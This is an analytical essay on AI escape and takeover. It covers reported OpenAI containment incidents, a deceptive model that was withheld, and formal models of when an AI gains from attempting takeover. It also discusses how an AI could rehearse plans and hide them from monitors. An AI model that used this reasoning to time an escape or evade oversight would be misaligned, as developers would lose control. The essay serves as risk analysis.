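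Shutting the model down took longer than it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

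OpenAI has since built a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system doesn't depend on the affected job carrying out an instruction. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, and OpenAI said that in September there had been "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", so a faster switch would have removed only part of the delay.

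OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's wider response. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before its release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also keep trying to break out of the company's own containment. These exercises give the defenders repeated tries too, because they can find and close gaps before a model uses them to escape.

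### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failure ends the series with chance d, for instance because people shut the AI down for good. Call the overall chance of success S. The AI succeeds at once with chance p. Otherwise it fails, with chance 1 − p, and survives the failure with chance 1 − d, which puts it back where it started. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

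and solving for S gives

S = p/(p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that each try works | Every failure is final | Half of failures are final | 5% are final | 1% are final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 95% | 99% |

An AI with a 10% chance of escaping at each try will probably fail overall if half its failures are final, but will probably succeed if only one in twenty is. Making failure less dangerous can therefore help it more than getting better at escaping. If half of failures are final, raising its chance per try from 10% to 50% gives it a 67% chance overall. Its overall chance is slightly higher if its chance per try stays at 10% but only 5% of failures are final.

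The formula is correct only if each try is independent and has the same odds, which often won't be true. An AI might put its chance of success at 10% because it thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's defences contain a gap it could use. If there is no gap, every try will fail, however many it makes.

The odds also change as both sides learn. Suppose the AI can always try again, but each failure teaches people enough to halve its next chance of success, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Its overall chance is then only about 19%, however often it tries. If the AI learned enough from each failure to keep its chance at 10%, it would eventually succeed. But a model that starts each task afresh learns nothing from an earlier failure unless it left notes or its training has changed it.

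### Copies and successors

An AI with many copies can make several attempts at once. If ten copies each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 65%. But copies of one model reason similarly and may all choose the same route, which brings the chance back towards 10%. One copy's failure can also affect the others. In September, OpenAI paused all its most capable models because of one model's behaviour.

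Whether "the AI" gets another try depends partly on what counts as the same AI. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent if they share a causal history and work towards the same outcome. He compares them to human clones. A selfish person's clones are different agents because each looks after itself, but an altruist's clones count as one because they all want the same thing. Carlsmith's definition also covers a new model that an old one has trained to share its goals, but not a model from another company that happens to have similar goals.

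A successor may give an AI a second try if both want the same outcome in the world, but not if the first AI cares only about its own continued running.

A developer that rejects a model may still train later ones from the same base. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model involved in the September incident. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. If Astra's faults arose in training after the base model, those future models may not have them, but any faults already in the base could return.

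### What people learn from a caught attempt

People can learn from failed attempts too. Carlsmith makes this point against the claim that humans get no chance to learn from mistakes with AI. They can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, but they might catch an AI trying to take over and study what it did. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising under conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. His main worry is that such practice may not teach people enough about an AI's motives, especially if the AI is trying to mislead them.

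Carlsmith also notes that anyone who relies on an AI being unable to do something is making a critical try with respect to that claim. In September, OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe enough, relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false, but the second held, which is why OpenAI was able to learn from the incident.

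Catching an attempt can prompt a search for gaps that nobody has used yet. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that in tests after the September incident, its agents found no easy route to the internet while hiding from the monitors, but they did find other weaknesses, which helped the company strengthen its defences. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released on 28 September during the pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

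But fixing one gap may leave others open, so an AI may still have other routes after it fails, or even after it succeeds and people notice. OpenAI had tightened its defences after July, but the September model still got through.

People also learn nothing from an attempt they miss. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* says that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a gap, since closed, that let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. It also says that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its models. If developers punish a model whenever they catch an attempt, the model may learn to stop trying or to avoid detection, and the developers can't easily tell which.

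People may also notice a warning and do too little about it. After the July incident, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, which promises to "halt further development" of a model at the highest level of risk until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

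OpenAI's record since July is mixed. It delayed training twice, withheld a model and agreed to let four independent evaluators examine its systems. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its safety standards must stay ahead of the risks of testing models internally. But its pauses lasted days or weeks, and it went on to train more capable systems.

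Detection and response both affect the AI's chance of success. If people notice half of all failed attempts and end the series every time they notice one, then d is 50%, and an AI with a 10% chance at each try eventually succeeds 18% of the time. If they notice just as many but end the series after only one in five of the failures they notice, d falls to 10% and the AI eventually succeeds 53% of the time.

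### Saklakov's model of when to act

An AI that could try to take over also has to decide when. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares two policies for an AI that people may shut down. The AI can cooperate for as long as they let it run, or seize control immediately.

The AI receives one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running. It values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth about half as much as an immediate one. While people remain in control, they shut the AI down with probability s at each step, and it receives nothing afterwards. Taking over reduces the AI's reward by C and takes one step, after which the AI is safe from shutdown forever. Saklakov assumes a takeover attempt always succeeds.

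The value of cooperating is the sum of the rewards the AI expects before it is shut down:

1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

The value of taking over is

γ/(1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 and takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses by taking over. The AI does better by taking over if C is less than about 49, or nearly half of everything it could gain.

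A less patient AI has less reason to fight. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, it would accept a cost of only about 3.7. With γ = 0.5, it wouldn't act even at no cost and with a 50% risk of shutdown, because it cares too little about the future that a takeover would secure. An AI with a strong enough aversion to harming or disobeying people, which Saklakov represents as a very high cost, wouldn't act either, however patient it was.

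Saklakov also argues that if people and the AI are rational and know each other's incentives, peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. Otherwise, people expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first. He notes that an AI expecting this has a stronger incentive to act, because its risk of shutdown has effectively gone up. This result assumes that each side knows what the other wants, but real developers may not know that their AI has any reason to fight.

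### Adding a chance of failure

The assumption that takeover always succeeds leaves out the very thing that makes a one-try step dangerous for the AI. The following extension, which is not part of Saklakov's model, gives an attempt a chance q of success and assumes that a failed attempt ends in permanent shutdown. If acting costs nothing otherwise, it pays only when

qγ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

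With γ = 0.99, a successful takeover is worth 99, so an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is at least the value of cooperating divided by 99.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |

A threatened AI might act on poor odds because it has little to lose. An AI with a 30% chance of success would keep cooperating if its risk of shutdown were 1%. If people became suspicious and the risk rose to 10%, it would do better to act at once, even though it would probably fail.

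Ordinary replacement could have the same effect. If each step lasts a week and a developer replaces each model after about 20 weeks on average, the weekly risk of replacement is 5%, and the AI needs only a 17% chance of success. But this applies only if the AI minds being replaced, and it loses much less if it expects its successor to pursue the same goals.

The threat of shutdown therefore makes attempts earlier and weaker. An AI that doesn't expect to be shut down may wait until it is almost certain to succeed, and people may get no warning. An AI under pressure is more likely to reveal itself in a failed attempt, but this is useful only if people learn from the failure. If ten successive models each made an attempt with a 9% chance of success, and people learned nothing from any of them, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time.

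The result also changes if failure isn't always final. An AI with a 10% chance of success on each try falls far short of the 51% it needs when the risk of shutdown is 1%. But if only one failure in twenty is final, its overall chance of success is 69%, and it should start trying immediately, as long as it can retry quickly.

### The value of waiting

In Saklakov's model, an AI that would gain by taking over should do so at once, because delay brings more risk of shutdown and no advantage. He says in a footnote that this might change if waiting made success more likely or reduced the cost. Economists have studied for decades when it is worth waiting before an irreversible step. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when its value if preserved was still uncertain. They showed that because development can't be undone and preserved land can still be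 developed later, the chance to learn more gives preservation an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can delay building a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by building, so the factory should be worth at least its cost plus the value of that option.

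For an AI, the extra value could come from better information. Suppose it faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step and doesn't know whether its plan has a 95% or a 15% chance of success. If the two are equally likely, the average is 55%, just above the 51% it needs. Acting now is worth about 54, compared with 50 for never acting. But if the AI can find out which is true by waiting ten steps, waiting is worth about 68, because it can then act only if the chance is 95% and otherwise keep cooperating.

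Waiting could also be valuable because the AI is growing stronger. An AI with a 60% chance of success today has an expected payoff of about 59 from acting now. If its chance will rise to 90% in 20 steps, waiting is worth about 76, even with an 18% chance that people will shut it down in the meantime.

At a 10% risk of shutdown per step, both results reverse. The AI whose chance is growing would have only a 12% chance of surviving the 20 steps, so waiting is worth about 17, while acting now is still worth 59. The AI that doubts its plan would gain nothing from the information, because it would act even with a 15% chance of success.

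Waiting also loses value if the AI's chances of success are falling. Its developer may be fixing security gaps, or another AI with different goals may be about to act first. Telling an AI that much stronger containment will arrive next month could give it a reason to act this month. The AI also has to gather information without revealing its intentions.

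## Whether rehearsal and forecasting can replace feedback

An AI that waits before acting can use the time to rehearse. If it learns enough beforehand, it may not need feedback during the step itself. Engineers also have to learn enough beforehand when they build something that nobody can repair once it is in use.

### What engineers could test beforehand

In July 1969, Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. NASA had already tested most of the journey on earlier missions. Robot landers had shown that the ground would bear a spacecraft, Apollo 8 had carried a crew around the Moon, and Apollo 9 had tested the lunar module in Earth orbit. Apollo 10 had flown a lunar module to within about 15 km of the surface, so only the last stretch was new.

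As Apollo 11 descended to the Moon, the lunar module's computer raised an alarm that the astronauts didn't recognise. The computer had more work than it could finish, because a radar that the landing didn't need was sending it signals. No test had revealed this fault. But in a simulation shortly before launch, a similar alarm had led the controllers to abandon a practice landing unnecessarily, and they had then written out the right response to every alarm. This time they knew within seconds that the crew could continue.

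Neil Armstrong saw that Apollo 11's computer was steering towards a crater full of boulders, so he flew past it and landed with less than a minute of fuel left. The landing therefore depended on feedback as well as rehearsal. It also wasn't a pure one-try step, because the crew could have aborted during most of the descent, and NASA could have tried again with Apollo 12 within months.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses two Mars probes to show how preparation falls short. One was Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine came back into use. The engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes and could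 test parts in a vacuum chamber, but nobody could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on the ground.

Viking 1 failed in a different way. After it landed on Mars in 1976, engineers could send it new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism doesn't make a distant machine accessible, since the mechanism itself can fail. He is right, but by then the lander had worked for more than six years on a mission planned for 90 days, so the case also shows how long an agent can keep working while it still receives feedback.

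Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, shows how a forecast can fail when it omits a physical process. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium for the reaction and had treated the lithium-7 as almost inert, but lithium-7 also produced tritium when fast neutrons struck it. The 1952 test of the first full-scale hydrogen device couldn't have revealed the mistake, because that device used liquid deuterium instead of lithium. More precise arithmetic wouldn't have corrected the forecast either if it still left out the lithium-7 reaction.

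Chaos caused none of these failures. A more intelligent planner might have asked a laboratory to measure lithium-7 more carefully, or checked the Viking update against the rest of the lander's memory. The leak on Mars Observer would have been harder to discover by thought alone, because it depended on how one valve behaved over many months.

### How much a clean record proves

If a step has a chance f of failing each time, the chance that n independent rehearsals all succeed is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. When f is 1%, 300 rehearsals will all succeed about 5% of the time, so a planner needs about 300 rehearsals without a failure to be 95% confident that the step fails less than 1% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, the planner needs about 3,000.

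An AI could easily run thousands of simulations, but they test a plan only against what the simulation includes. If there is a 10% chance that the simulation omits something fatal to the plan, a million successful runs still leave roughly a 10% chance of failure. The planner has to find the omission some other way, usually by comparing the simulation with reality.

### Predicting how people will respond

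A coup or a first strike also depends on people, and researchers have tested how well language models can predict human behavior. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict the direction and relative size of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model couldn't have remembered those results.

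Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used language models to predict the results of 276 experiments that economists had run in everyday settings. The predictions were correct 78% of the time. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were particularly hard to predict, which suggests that it may also be hard to predict whether soldiers will fire on a crowd.

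More data can improve such predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before this training, and 13% better than predictions from GPT-4o, a more general model.

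Individuals are harder to predict than averages. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) cites an experiment by Petrov and colleagues in which GPT-4 was given extensive biographical information about a person but still couldn't reproduce that person's answers to psychological questionnaires. Better information about people helps, according to *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). But in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), models that had read a scholar's past research mostly imitated it. Human judges classed at least 89% of the outputs as imitation or failed attempts to reproduce how the scholar thought, although the judges agreed only moderately.

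A simulation can also match a group's overall behavior without matching that of its members. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a version of Llama 4 played a game in which people on a network choose whether to cooperate. The simulated groups cooperated much as human groups do, but their members varied less than real people and didn't adjust to one another in the same way. This may not matter for a survey, but a simulation that got only the average right would have missed the one cautious garrison commander whose hesitation ended the coup in the earlier example.

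*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) adds that correctly predicting the direction of an effect doesn't establish that a simulation is valid, and that researchers still need human data to estimate the effect's size. A plotter who knows that a broadcast will make officers more willing to join also needs to know whether it will persuade enough of them.

### Crises without precedent

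Good results on familiar experiments may not carry over to new situations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with human predictions on novel scenarios. If a scenario was in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the answer. Many studies also use well-known games, and *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) points out that success in these is weak evidence about what happens when the rules or incentives change.

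*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested Llama, an open model from Meta, on predicting whether violence would escalate. The test included 210 cases from countries whose conflicts get little news coverage, such as Burkina Faso and South Sudan. Llama predicted escalation in all 210, but violence escalated in only about a quarter of them. Apparently, the model had learned what kind of country each was but could not tell one month from another.

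Prediction is harder when people interact. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) includes tests on Diplomacy, a board game in which players write secret orders and reveal them simultaneously. When the players' moves interacted heavily, one specially trained setup did no better than assuming that a player's own orders would take effect exactly as written.

An unprecedented crisis combines these difficulties. In September 2007, savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, in the first run on a major British bank since the nineteenth century. The bank had records of millions of ordinary withdrawals, but they couldn't show what customers would do once they saw others queuing. Each saver's decision depended on what the rest seemed likely to do, and nobody had recent experience of such a run. A takeover attempt would be even less familiar, and although the AI could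 simulate it many times, it would have no real case to check the simulation against. In Payne's crisis games, a deadline was enough to upset forecasts based on past behaviour.

The queues of savers shrank after the government guaranteed their deposits, which gave every saver, however nervous, a reason to go home. An AI that found an equally general way to affect people's choices could manage with a crude simulation, but it would have to predict that one effect correctly.

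### AI and the best human forecasters

An AI could also try to forecast events directly, without simulating people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

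AI has improved quickly since then. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

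It happened a little sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. A system from Cassi AI scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

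The comparison between AI and superforecasters is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. The institute uses statistics to compare scores on different questions and accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago, though it sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. Another reason for caution is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after allowing for the number of entrants.

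Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores for a team of the best bots. Zero means the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
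|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, though four of them beat every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI won the open-entry Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

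Some sceptics of AI forecasting have changed their minds. De Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained teams without clearly passing them. Their reasoning can now be tested, because if people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should level off at about its present level. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He roughly estimates that if a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the best possible forecaster would on average have given it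 between 54% and 62%.

Such a gain wouldn't make a risky step safe, but it could be more useful to a planner that can wait for a favourable moment and is right when it is confident.

### Short and long horizons

These results concern questions that resolve within days or months, whereas the chaos objection is mainly about plans that take years. The Metaculus Cup, for instance, lasts four months. A forecaster at the company Mantic, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks people still have an edge over longer periods, though nobody has been able to test this properly.

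A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues poses a problem for the objection. It found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Under the simple horizon formula, better starting information couldn't plausibly explain this fivefold difference. If the margin were 100 times the ordinary forecasters' starting error, the superforecasters' starting error would have had to be a hundred million times smaller than theirs. More likely, the superforecasters paid attention to things that change slowly. Up to about a year ahead, skill seems to help more than Barak and Edelman's claim of diminishing returns suggests, at least at human levels of skill.

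Evidence about the accuracy of longer-range forecasts is poor. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most old forecasts are too vague to check or give no probabilities. Forecasters can't learn from their mistakes if they wait ten years for each result, as *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) explains. An AI has the same difficulty, although its developers can test it on past events that it hasn't read about.

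Games allow faster tests. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations, and asked them to predict what would happen later. For nine models, the average error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30. This is slower than exponential growth, since the horizon was seven times as long. But on yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 to 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 the models would have scored by answering 50% every time.

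The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. In a related analysis, a model forecast the level that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell below that level. A planner with this fault would leave much too small a safety margin. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, the game's computer players follow fixed rules, so they should be easier to predict than people.

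*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with a prediction market at different times before each question resolved. Several models were more accurate than the market well in advance, but the market overtook them in the final hours because it absorbed news faster. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made models' forecasts worse because they relied on rumours, which may partly explain why they fell behind. An AI about to take a one-try step would need to handle such last-minute information well.

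An AI planning a takeover would also need a different kind of forecast from those that tournaments test. It would have to know what will happen if it acts, and how that differs from what would happen otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best humans. The AI would have to forecast its rivals' progress as well as people's reactions, and forecasts about AI have been poor too. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one.

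### Experiments that take time

If a plan needs new technology, such as a weapon, the AI also has to learn how the physical world behaves. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this takes time however clever the agent is, because somebody has to test its hypotheses.

In Luuk's simulation, an agent searches for useful discoveries by choosing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is the probability β that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of one at random. Each test takes the same time for every agent. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

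β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk compares a superintelligent agent, with β = 0.9, to a regular one, with β = 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 95% and 55%, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, the chances are about 90% and 11%, and it is 8.3 times as fast. However hard the problem is, it can't be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1).

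The full simulation, in which discoveries build on one another, gave similar results. The superintelligent agent finished an easy task 1.8 times as fast as the regular agent. When 75% of the hypotheses were worthless, it was 7.5 times as fast, because the regular agent wasted more time. The superintelligent agent's own time rose only from 12 steps to 13.

Both of these tasks used quick tests. Luuk also ran versions in which the agent started with less knowledge and most hypotheses were worthless. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis had to wait for test results, needing 9.4 units of time with tests as fast as software allows and 902 with physical tests that took a hundred times as long.

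Some of this follows from how Luuk built the model. The ceiling of nine comes from the values chosen for β, and the model assumes that each test examines one hypothesis. A clever experimenter can often rule out many hypotheses with one test. To find which of 1,000 components is faulty, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but if a single test can show which half contains the fault, ten are enough. The model also leaves out knowledge that an agent could gain by reasoning alone. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but confirmed it only in 2012. That reply is fair for new physics, but it matters less for a plan that relies on known technology, and Luuk accepts that purely digital plans can avoid the delay.

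Experiments on people may also be slow for social reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect societies to limit how fast AI can experiment on people and organisations. But these limits would not restrain an AI that could run experiments without permission.

### Whether others would notice the rehearsal

Realistic rehearsals tend to be visible to outsiders. The bomb's designers learned about lithium-7 from the Castle Bravo test, but its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used Japanese measurements of the fallout to work out how the bomb produced much of its energy.

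The risk of being noticed increases with every rehearsal. Suppose an AI needs the 300 clean rehearsals from the earlier example and people have a 1% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice none is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. An AI that rehearsed only ten times would stay hidden about 90% of the time but learn far less.

A rehearsal can be seen without giving away the plan. In 1973, Egypt repeatedly moved troops towards the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel called up reserves in May at considerable expense, and no attack came. When Egypt massed its forces again in October, many Israeli officials thought it was another exercise, and the attack surprised them. An AI could similarly hide rehearsals among its ordinary work. If a company asked it to test thousands of advertisements, for example, it might learn which messages make people act without checking. That would teach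 it about everyday persuasion, but not about how officials behave in an emergency.

Simulations are easier to conceal than exercises, but they still use computers. If an AI runs on its developer's machines, an unexplained simulation of a government may appear in the developer's records. Luuk recommends monitoring how AI systems probe the systems around them. Once the AI has its own machines, it can rehearse privately.

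An AI could also practise each part of a plan separately, so that no rehearsal looked like a takeover. It might test its hacking on one network and its persuasion on an unrelated group of people. NASA also practised parts of the Moon landing separately, but it announced its flights and could rehearse the steps in order, until only the last 15 km of the descent was untried. An AI that had to keep the parts unconnected would not learn how they worked together until it carried out the plan.
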